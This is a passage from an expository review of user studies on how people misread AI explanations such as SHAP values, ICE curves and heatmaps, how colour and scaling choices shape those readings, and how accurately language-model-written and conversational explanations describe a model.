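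No group received routing without scope disclosure. The researchers left out this condition because the first chatbot had worked that way and hadn't reliably corrected people in the interviews. But the nine people interviewed didn't take the same test, so we can't tell how much of the full chatbot's advantage came from combining the two parts and how much a second explanation would have achieved alone.

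The experiment also covered only two types of explanation, one credit scenario and mostly non-technical people. The chatbot chose the right tool in only 83 of the 100 responses that the researchers checked by hand. Even with the full remedy, people failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### Misreading explanations that are exactly right

Faulty explanations of the black-box neural network may have contributed to the errors in these studies, but *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that people also draw wrong conclusions from faithful explanations. The researchers tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of two models that predicted a person's risk of disease, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Both models were readable, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful.

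Each participant saw four explanations: the model itself, a global ranking of features, a counterfactual, and a *decision surface* (a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary). For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be determined to be true or false from the explanation. For example, a global ranking shows that glucose is the model's most important feature, but not whether a higher insulin level would increase the predicted risk.

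Four of the eight statements could not be inferred from the explanation, but participants chose "impossible to infer" fewer than two times on average. On those four statements, the best result was 39% correct, for the counterfactual, compared with 33% from guessing. On the statements that could be judged from the explanation, 85% of participants were right for the decision surface, 68% for the ranking, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself.

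Understanding what an explanation shows doesn't seem to protect people from reading too much into it. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants who did well on the settled statements were no better than the rest on the unsettled ones. Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads, which has less support. Counterfactuals fit this conclusion, since they were hard to understand and people over-interpreted them less. But the model itself was just as hard to understand, and people over-interpreted it about as often as the two easy explanations. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been trickier.

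For the ranking and the model itself, participants who wrongly judged an unsettled statement true or false were more confident than those who correctly answered that they couldn't infer it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described a similar overconfidence, which they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found that people think they understand everyday devices until someone asks them to explain how the devices work, and then lower their estimate. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who read SHAP values.

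Participants played private lenders on a crowdlending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each, and colours showed how much each feature raised or lowered that risk. They could load more requests or invent their own. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, then explained in writing how it worked, predicted its output for eight questions and saw their results. They rated their understanding again after each step. Forty people did this with a researcher present, and 107 did it alone online.

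Over the whole procedure, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings. They had reason to, since on average they got 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions right, respectively, and guessing would have given 1.86.

The supervised group fits the original illusion well, since 48% lowered their ratings just after writing their explanations. In the online group only 25% did so, and the average rating didn't fall significantly until people saw their results. That later fall may just be a reasonable response to a bad mark.

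It is also unclear how much of the illusion came from the SHAP values. The online group first spent up to five minutes with the predictions alone, then rated their understanding at 4.33. The SHAP values raised the rating to 4.75, and the test results lowered it to 3.64. So people were overconfident before they saw any explanation, and the explanation made them slightly more so.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they turned local explanations into false general rules. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, missing that another feature, such as gender, also affected the risk. Some assumed that a feature always pushes the risk in one direction and called the model illogical when it didn't. At lender B, a first loan lowers the score but a second and third raise it, which would baffle anyone with that assumption.

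### Data scientists make mistakes too

*Explanation Navigator*'s participants were laypeople, and *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports evidence that novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. Expertise reduces these problems but does not eliminate them.

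Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to examine a black-box model, and six used charts from a generalized additive model, which people can read directly. All had a tutorial on their tool. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked questions that should have brought them to light:

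| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary brackets | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which might not suit a current model | 10 of 11 |

The false ages made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38, but most participants still missed the problem. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and people leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious. They did so even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though less so if they had more experience.

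Eleven people are too few to compare the two tools reliably. But more than half of them used a readable model, so post-hoc explanation can't account for all their mistakes. Some participants trusted a tool partly because it was publicly available and produced charts.

### Why do people make these errors?

People may make these errors because they treat models like other people, overrate their own understanding, or lack information they need to interpret the explanation correctly.

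Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people make sense of a model's behaviour as they would a person's, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If a self-driving car speeds because dirt on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, people will naturally think the car "believed" the limit was 50. When an explanation leaves out part of this kind of account, people fill the gap by imagining what they would have been thinking in the model's place. For example, a saliency map over a text might highlight the word "she". A reader may assume the model used the word to identify someone's gender, when the model actually used it to work out which person the sentence was about. The reader will then make wrong predictions about other sentences.

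Jacovi and colleagues derive such failures from psychological research, not from an experiment of their own. Their account fits words and pictures better than the credit charts, because someone who ranks features by the steepness of a curve doesn't seem to be imagining what the model was thinking. The account may explain why all nine interviewees expected one applicant's curve to apply to everyone, since we expect a fair loan officer to treat applicants alike. But people could easily make the same assumption about a formula.

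Overconfidence can explain why people keep drawing conclusions when they run out of information, but not why they reach one wrong conclusion rather than another. People also weren't uniformly overconfident. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study were less confident about the unsettled statements (67 out of 100 on average) than about the settled ones (72), so some of them may have sensed a difference without acting on it.

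The idea of leaky explanations better predicts which questions people will get wrong, namely those whose answers depend on hidden details of the method. It also predicts that people will make fewer errors if told those details. This scope disclosure did reduce errors, by 21 percentage points for SHAP values and 18 for ICE curves, but most remained. So missing information is probably one cause among several. The researchers accept that biases can influence which assumptions people make, and argue that these assumptions do harm when the explanation leaves out the facts that would correct them.

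People may also assume that a chart contains the answer simply because a researcher shows it to them and asks a question about it, as in a school exam. This could explain some of the interview results. It explains the online test less well, because "cannot tell" was always an option there, but people may still have felt that choosing it was giving up.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

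Existing studies can't show how much each cause contributes, because none of them varied one while holding the others fixed. Some fairly simple experiments could:

- **Change the supposed decision-maker.** Researchers could show everyone the same chart and tell some people that it explains an AI's decision, some that it explains a loan officer's, and some that it explains a formula in a spreadsheet. If people misread models because they treat them like humans, the spreadsheet group should make fewer errors.
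- **Compare a specific note with a general warning.** One group would learn that SHAP values are relative to an average and don't show the effect of a change. Another would learn only that people tend to overestimate what they can infer from charts. If overconfidence is the main cause, the warning should work about as well as the note. It might also make people doubt conclusions that the explanation does support, which the note shouldn't.
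- **Describe the method without its consequences.** People could learn how SHAP compares an applicant with the average, and show that they remember it, without hearing which conclusions this rules out. If they still treat −5 as advice, a lack of information can't be the whole problem.
- **Pay people for admitting they can't tell.** A correct "cannot tell" could earn as much as any other correct answer, and a wrong answer could cost money. If errors fell sharply, many of the original answers were probably guesses rather than beliefs.

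## How do colour, layout and scale change the reading of an explanation?

People usually see attributions as bars or coloured patches rather than raw numbers. The software's developers decide how to draw them, and those decisions can change what readers conclude even when the attributions stay the same.

### From numbers to a picture

For a colour photograph, an attribution method usually returns three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A program then turns them into a heatmap in roughly these steps:

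1. Combine the three numbers into one, and keep or drop its sign.
2. Smooth away the speckle.
3. Clip extreme values.
4. Rescale the rest to the brightness range of a screen.
5. Assign colours.
6. Lay the result over the photograph.

The first step, combining a pixel's attributions across colour channels into one value, can decide whether the pixel seems to matter. Suppose the three channels have attributions of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0, which makes the pixel look irrelevant. Their maximum is 0.4, which makes it look like evidence for the label. The largest absolute value is 0.5, but it comes from the channel that counted against the label. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compare these options for networks that detect damaged barley grains and warn that some discard the sign.

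Dropping the sign is sometimes reasonable. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a ball can produce negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. For photographs, they found that absolute values gave clearer maps. But in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn that maps without signs can look alike for two very different networks, as some did when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights.

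Smoothing alters more than the picture. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

*M* is the original map and each *ε* is a fresh sample of noise. About 50 copies are enough for a smooth result. Han and colleagues' comparison of eight methods implies that the average describes the network over a wider neighbourhood than the plain gradient does, so it is a different explanation, not just a cleaner image of the same one. Smilkov and colleagues admit that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle is meaningless or the network relies on scattered pixels.

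Some programs also multiply the map by the photograph, which makes the map look sharper. The sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Where the software stores black as zero, the map can never highlight black pixels, so a network could correctly recognise a black ball on a white background and the map would still not highlight the ball. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) argues against the practice for this kind of reason, calling the improvement artificial.

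Clipping is harder to avoid, because a few pixels usually have far larger attributions than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat". When they made brightness proportional to attribution, only about 500 of roughly a million pixels were visible, and those held 7.7% of the total attribution. The map showed only some of the boat's water jets. Across 63 images, covering 80% of the attribution took around 150,000 pixels.

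They then found the faintest pixel a viewer would need to see to take in 75% of the attribution. The brightest pixel's attribution was 25 times as large. On a screen with 255 levels of brightness, the fainter pixel would have a level of about 10, which looks black. After they clipped attributions above the 99th percentile to that percentile's value, the ratio fell to 5 and the pixel's level rose to about 50, which is visible. But the top 1% of pixels then all look equally important.

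Other researchers clip values at both ends of the range. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to the lowest value, which leaves about four-fifths of the map blank. This would make any network's map look fairly concentrated, as though the network relied on a few small regions.

### Two maps that look the same

The next step is to rescale the values. Many programs divide each map by its own maximum, so the strongest pixel always gets full brightness. Suppose the largest attribution is 0.90 in one image and 0.009 in another, and each image also has a pixel with half the maximum and one with a tenth of it:

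| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.90, 0.45, 0.09 | 0.009, 0.0045, 0.0009 |
| Brightness if each map has its own scale | 255, 128, 26 | 255, 128, 26 |
| Brightness if both maps share a scale | 255, 128, 26 | 3, 1, 0 |

Two attribution maps drawn on separate colour scales can look equally intense even when every attribution in the first is a hundred times as large as in the second. With SHAP or Integrated Gradients, a map of tiny values can mean that the prediction hardly differed from the baseline.

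Tětková and colleagues recommend one scale for a whole set of images, based on the 99th percentile of the set so that a single outlier doesn't darken everything else. This makes the maps comparable, but it turns Image 2 black, so a viewer can't see which part of that image mattered most. Scaling each map separately and printing its maximum beside it would let viewers see this and still compare the maps. A shared scale also helps only within one method, because different methods return numbers of very different sizes.

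A common alternative, *min-max scaling*, sets the lowest value in each map to 0 and the highest to 1. If a map runs from 0 to 0.9, an irrelevant pixel with an attribution of 0 is black. If one other pixel has an attribution of −0.9, the irrelevant pixel is shown at half brightness, because (0 + 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that in images with one exceptionally low value, almost the whole picture lit up as the object. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested maps of where a network detects a given concept, using images with and without a synthetic tag. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the apparent response in images without the tag.

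Bar charts have the same problem. If a lender's website stretches every applicant's SHAP chart to fill the screen, the bars for contributions of −5 and +15 points look identical to those for −0.5 and +1.5.

Colours can also mislead because their meaning varies between tools. SHAP charts use red for features that raise the output. ELI5, a Python package that lists contributions in a coloured table, uses green for those features and red for features that lower the output. Someone who switches between the two without checking the legend could mistake the direction of a feature's effect.

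### What eye doctors preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of the same attributions from a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. Two of the doctors judged each photograph, first making their own diagnosis and then choosing the display that better supported it.

For 87 photographs, doctors compared a plain map with one clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles, and preferred the plain map about two to one. The plain map missed important features more often, but the clipped map more often highlighted features the doctors considered irrelevant. For another 51 photographs, they compared the clipped map with outlines around the most important regions, which leave the photograph uncovered. They preferred the outlines, again about two to one, even though the outlines missed more features.

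The researchers measured success by preference because they had no correct map to compare with, and they didn't test whether any display improved diagnosis. Preference is a risky measure here. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the photograph that had nothing to do with the disease. The researchers suspected that certain cameras had taken more of the pictures of diseased eyes and that the network had learned to recognise the camera. A doctor would reasonably call the notch irrelevant and prefer a display without it, but a developer would need to see it.

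### Clearer displays can lower trust

Charts of a few features avoid most of the problems of pixel-based explanations, but their design still affects how people read them. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) classified 26 visualisations from 20 explanation tools by 27 yes-or-no questions, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect and whether the chart gives the size of that effect as a number. They then ran 11 online surveys with 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

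Participants saw explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loans. The model was heavily biased. On test data it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Everyone saw seven scenarios, of which three were about men, three were about women, and one compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions. After each scenario, participants answered questions about what the chart showed, whether the model was fair and how far they trusted it.

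In six of the surveys, 438 people each saw one existing type of chart. These are the average scores:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| ICE curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the charts better trusted the model less (correlation −0.28). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third variable, suggested that perceived bias explained the link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. After accounting for perceived bias, comprehension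 had no significant link with trust.

The two SHAP charts show the same numbers in different layouts. A waterfall plot gives each feature its own bar, while a force plot puts all the contributions into a single bar. People understood them about equally well, but those who saw the force plot perceived more bias and trusted the model less. With about 73 people per chart, some of that gap may be due to chance.

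The low comprehension scores for ICE curves and anchors are less informative. One of the questions asked which feature had the most predictive power, which neither type of explanation is meant to show. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this for ICE curves. So the table mixes the effects of display with those of explanation type.

### Changing the model or changing the picture

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments, each comparing two groups. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

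| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit values to ICE curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Make bias less visible, with the same model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, some participants could see the size and direction of each feature's effect by moving the mouse over the curves. They understood more, noticed more bias and trusted the model less than the others did. The mouse-over added information as well as changing the display, because the curves alone don't determine how much each feature contributed.

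In the second, everyone saw a chart that combined the most helpful elements of the existing ones. One group saw explanations of the biased model, and the other saw explanations of a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Participants appropriately trusted the fairer model more.

The third experiment kept the biased model and compared two versions of the combined chart. The more complicated version added ICE curves when participants moved the mouse over a feature, and the simpler one removed the axes. People who saw the complicated version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although they understood the chart almost as well. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

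Changing the chart raised trust by 0.20, nearly half as much as making the model fairer did. A company that judges its explanations by how much customers trust the model therefore can't tell whether it has improved the model or hidden a fault. It would also have reason to choose ICE curves, which produced the most trust but the least awareness of bias of the six existing charts, and to consider adding explicit values to them a failure. The second experiment used a better test, which checks whether people trust a good model more than a bad one when both come with the same display.

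These effects are modest compared with that of the loan decision participants expected. They trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them (*d* = 1.26). The results may also not apply to less familiar kinds of bias. Sex discrimination is well known, and some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because sex was one of its listed features. Participants also reported their trust in a survey rather than making decisions with consequences.

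### Three colour maps and a task nobody could do

Colour can also affect how sure people feel. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose the CUE model (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), in which a reader first perceives an explanation, then comprehends it and then interprets it. They tested the model by changing only the colours of heatmaps, which should affect perception first and, through it, the later stages.

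The study recruited 455 people online, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each person saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the AI's prediction was correct. The heatmaps used one of three colour maps. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer range from blue to red, and Cividis was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

Participants averaged 51.4% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, or 8.2 correct answers out of 16, where random guessing would average 50%. Their average confidence was 73%. They also seem to have said yes too often. If the study counts "the AI is correct" as the positive answer, which is the natural reading, participants accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

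Accuracy didn't differ significantly between colour maps, or between people with and without impairments. Labarta and colleagues interpret this as a sign that colour changes how people experience an explanation but not how well they perform with it. The evidence for this is weak. Participants were close to guessing, possibly because the heatmaps didn't contain the answer, so a bad colour map could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

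The differences in experience were clearer. People with impairments felt less confident, made more effort and rated the process as less efficient. The researchers expected Cividis to narrow these gaps, but the gaps were wider with Cividis than with BWR. They measured each gap on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that every person without an impairment gave a better rating than every person with one:

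| Colour map | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

This is a good reason to test an accessible design on the people it is for, but not a strong reason to abandon Cividis. The impaired group included people with low vision as well as several dozen with colour blindness, and Cividis was designed only for colour blindness. The paper says that everyone saw all three colour maps, but its p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm fit a sample of about 110 people, not 455. The wider gaps may therefore come from that smaller sample.

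The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is more credible because Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) found something similar in *Perceived System Predictability*. They developed a six-item questionnaire about how predictable a system feels and used it with 200 people who had to predict a text classifier's output. Explanations changed how predictable the classifier felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. People who trusted the classifier more tended to predict it less well, which is another reason not to use trust as a measure of understanding.

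### Coloured words

A heatmap over text looks easier to read than one over a photograph because each word has a single colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read those colours accurately. They showed each of 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews, with some words in a deeper red than others, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. The colours were random, so a word's colour was the only guide to the right answer.

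Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did take the explanation into account. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, and words in longer sentences as less important. They rated words with strong positive or negative meanings as more important, as though they were partly reporting how they would have judged the review themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Ratings also rose gradually during the study.

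The researchers repeated the study in German with 25 people and then in English with 60, this time using real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, later ran a similar study on sentences from Wikipedia, with 64 people seeing random colours and 36 seeing SHAP values. This table shows which factors had a significant effect in the first four of these studies:

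| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German, random colours | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence's place in the study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour's rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |

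Only word length had an effect every time, including with SHAP values. The other effects seem to depend on the language, the text or the attributions. Some may also be chance findings, since each study tested many factors.

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word affects how people read the colour of its neighbour, as with "New" and "York" in "New York". When the colours were random, people's ratings of a word moved towards the importance of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase, so a deep red "New" made "York" seem more important. A deeper red on an unrelated neighbour made the word seem less important. When the colours showed SHAP values, words on the right in the same phrase affected the ratings, moving them towards or away from their own importance depending on how strong the rated word's colour was. It is therefore fairly clear that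 neighbouring words affect ratings, but how they do so is not clear enough to correct for.

### Two attempts at correction

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in a study of 60 people. Each person saw 50 sentences in the original colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts.

The bar charts put a bar of the same width above every word, with fixed marks for 0 and 1. Word length no longer affected the ratings, which supports the researchers' explanation that longer words had seemed more important because they filled a larger coloured box. But the colour's rank within the sentence still affected the ratings, although the researchers had expected the fixed marks to stop people from judging words against each other.

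To correct the colours, the researchers used ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker. The ratings no longer drifted during the study, but word length now distorted them in a different way, and just as badly. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies.

Bar charts seem safer than corrected colours, which no longer match the attributions they are supposed to show. The correction is also fitted to the average participant in an earlier study, who may read colours differently from the current user. Jacovi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about colouring individual words at all, since people read in phrases. A program could instead give "New York" a single colour, but someone would have to decide which words belong together.

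### Faults that no picture can fix

Design can help when different attributions look the same. A shared scale makes the difference between 0.90 and 0.009 visible, a signed colour map distinguishes evidence for a label from evidence against it, and bars of equal width stop a long word from looking more important than a short one. But if different models have the same attributions, no chart of those attributions can show how the models differ. This is the case for our applicant, who has the same SHAP values at lenders A and B.

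A better picture also cannot help if the attributions have little to do with the model. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and wanted heatmaps that a moderator could show as evidence. They tested each map by deleting the region it highlighted and checking whether the detector's score fell more than with a random map. One version of the detector wrongly called 96 out of 100 edited photographs real, and for that version they could not show that any heatmap was better than a random one. For an improved version, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones.

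A moderator could not have told these cases apart by looking, because a map can be smooth and convincing whether or not the detector responds to the region it highlights. Even finding the edited area is poor evidence that a map reflects the detector. The best map in the study located edits about as well as a plain blob in the centre of the picture, and the blob doesn't depend on the detector.

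## Do explanations in words and conversation work better?

Words avoid some of the problems of charts. A sentence has no colour scale or axis to interpret, and a borrower who has never seen a SHAP chart can read "your two loans counted slightly against you". But a sentence can add information that isn't in the numbers it describes, so it matters how the words are connected to the model's computation.

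Language models can produce explanations in three ways, shown here for lender A's applicant. In the last row, the lender has replaced its table with a language model that does the scoring itself.

| Arrangement | Possible answer | What ties the words to the score |
|---|---|---|
| A language model describes another method's output | "Your payment record helped you most, and your two loans counted slightly against you." | The SHAP values in the prompt, which anyone who has them can compare with the text |
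| A conversation runs explanations on request | "With one loan, your score would be 60." | A program that runs the scoring model and reports the result |
| A language model explains its own answer | "I gave you 50 points because of your two loans." | No guaranteed tie; people can test it by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes |

### Describing attributions in prose

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether a written description helps people looking at a chart. They recruited 128 people online and showed them seven explanations, including a SHAP chart, a LIME chart and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each explanation twice, once on its own and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that had received the picture and some facts about the model that the picture explained.

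Each time, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. The text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Rated understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results.

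Both ratings measure perceptions, and the study had no comprehension test. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. Chromik and colleagues found signs of such an illusion in people who had read SHAP values. The rise in trust also doesn't show that people understood more. In the loan surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, people who understood the charts better trusted the biased model less.

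The texts also did more than interpret the charts, because the researchers asked in their prompt for any relevant accuracy improvements and a conclusion about how the chart helps real users. The text about the circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That figure is a reason to trust the system even for someone who can't read the heatmap, and people who saw only the chart weren't given it. The circuit board had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest in trust.

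### Do the descriptions stay accurate?

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) devised an automatic check for such texts, which they call narratives. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. It lists each feature's rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction, all according to the narrative. A program then compares the list with the SHAP table.

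Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied this check to five language models. They took 400 people whom a model had judged unfavourably, 100 from each of four datasets on credit, employment, school and law school. Each language model received the person's details and three largest SHAP values and wrote an explanation of the decision. These are the percentages it got right:

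| Language model | Direction of effect | Order of importance | Feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 |

The most common error was what Van den Bulck and colleagues call a *plausible falsehood*, which sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In 86% of the direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. It sometimes also misstated facts, writing that employees with outside job offers had received few.

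Such errors can fall unevenly on different groups. In the employment data, 53% of women and 26% of men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part to 38% of the narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. Narratives were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

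Developers can reduce such errors by choosing a better language model or by checking its output. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that compares each narrative with the SHAP table and sends back any errors in rank, direction or value for correction.

That check can't cover the reasons that a narrative adds. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their language models to suggest why each feature might matter, because that makes a better story. A narrative about football might explain that fouls lower a team's chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play, but the SHAP values contain only the effect of the fouls. They tried scoring such reasons by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". But low perplexity shows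 at most that a reason is plausible, not that it has anything to do with the model being explained.

A narrative can also mislead even when it matches the SHAP values exactly. In the earlier example where lender A required 70 points, the refused applicant's one loan had a SHAP value of +5, so the check would mark "your loan counted against you" as an error. But closing the loan would get the applicant approved, so they might learn more from that sentence than from one that matches the SHAP value.

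Van den Bulck and colleagues didn't show their narratives to readers, so we don't know how many people the false ones would convince. A rejected applicant who receives only the text would have little chance of noticing the errors, because most of them fit what people expect a lender or employer to care about.

### Asking questions about a model

A conversation can give people explanations without letting a language model write the answers. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built an early system of this kind, which works in four steps:

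1. The user types a question, such as what would happen to a patient's predicted risk if glucose fell by ten.
2. A language model translates the question into a command. The system prevents it from producing anything that isn't a valid command.
3. A program runs the command on the model and the data.
4. The system inserts the result into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

The language model can translate a question into the wrong command, but it doesn't generate the result itself. On three sets of test questions, the best version produced exactly the right command 64% to 77% of the time. When the command is wrong, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The reply states what it covers, for example "data with age greater than 30", which gives the user a chance to notice the error.

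TalkToModel also chooses among attribution methods. Unless the user asks for a particular one, it tries SHAP and four versions of LIME with different neighbourhoods, then keeps the one whose top features change the prediction most when altered. This spares the user a technical decision. But lender B's loans had a different slope in each neighbourhood, so the method it picks can change what the answer means.

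Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers ten questions about a diabetes model, half to be answered with TalkToModel and half with a dashboard. With TalkToModel, the participants answered 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right, while with the dashboard they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. Thirteen people with graduate-level knowledge of machine learning made no errors with TalkToModel but got only 62.5% of their dashboard answers right.

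These questions had definite answers that people could look up with either tool. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' dashboard errors came from two questions about the top features for one patient, and finding those features took several steps. So the study shows that conversation makes information easier to find, but it doesn't show that people interpret the information correctly. The first chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* also gave relevant answers, but people still kept their misreadings.

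### Conversation and over-reliance

Convenient explanations may also make people too willing to agree with a model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. They first decided alone, and could change their decision after seeing the recommendation of an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

The first group saw only the recommendation. The second could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and the third got the same explanations from a chatbot with menus. The fourth group had a chatbot that also prompted them to check the features behind their own first decision. For the fifth group, GPT-4 interpreted questions, chose an explanation and wrote the reply.

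| | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Menu chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations gave up right answers significantly more often than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group did so more often than the dashboard group. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on the study and the dashboard group spent 34.

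The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that conversation improved understanding. People who used the menu chatbots didn't rate their understanding significantly higher than dashboard users did. The GPT-4 group did worse than the other explanation groups on the one objective measure, which compared the three features people considered most important with the SHAP ranking. That measure is also flawed, because the researchers asked which features influenced people's own decisions, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly.

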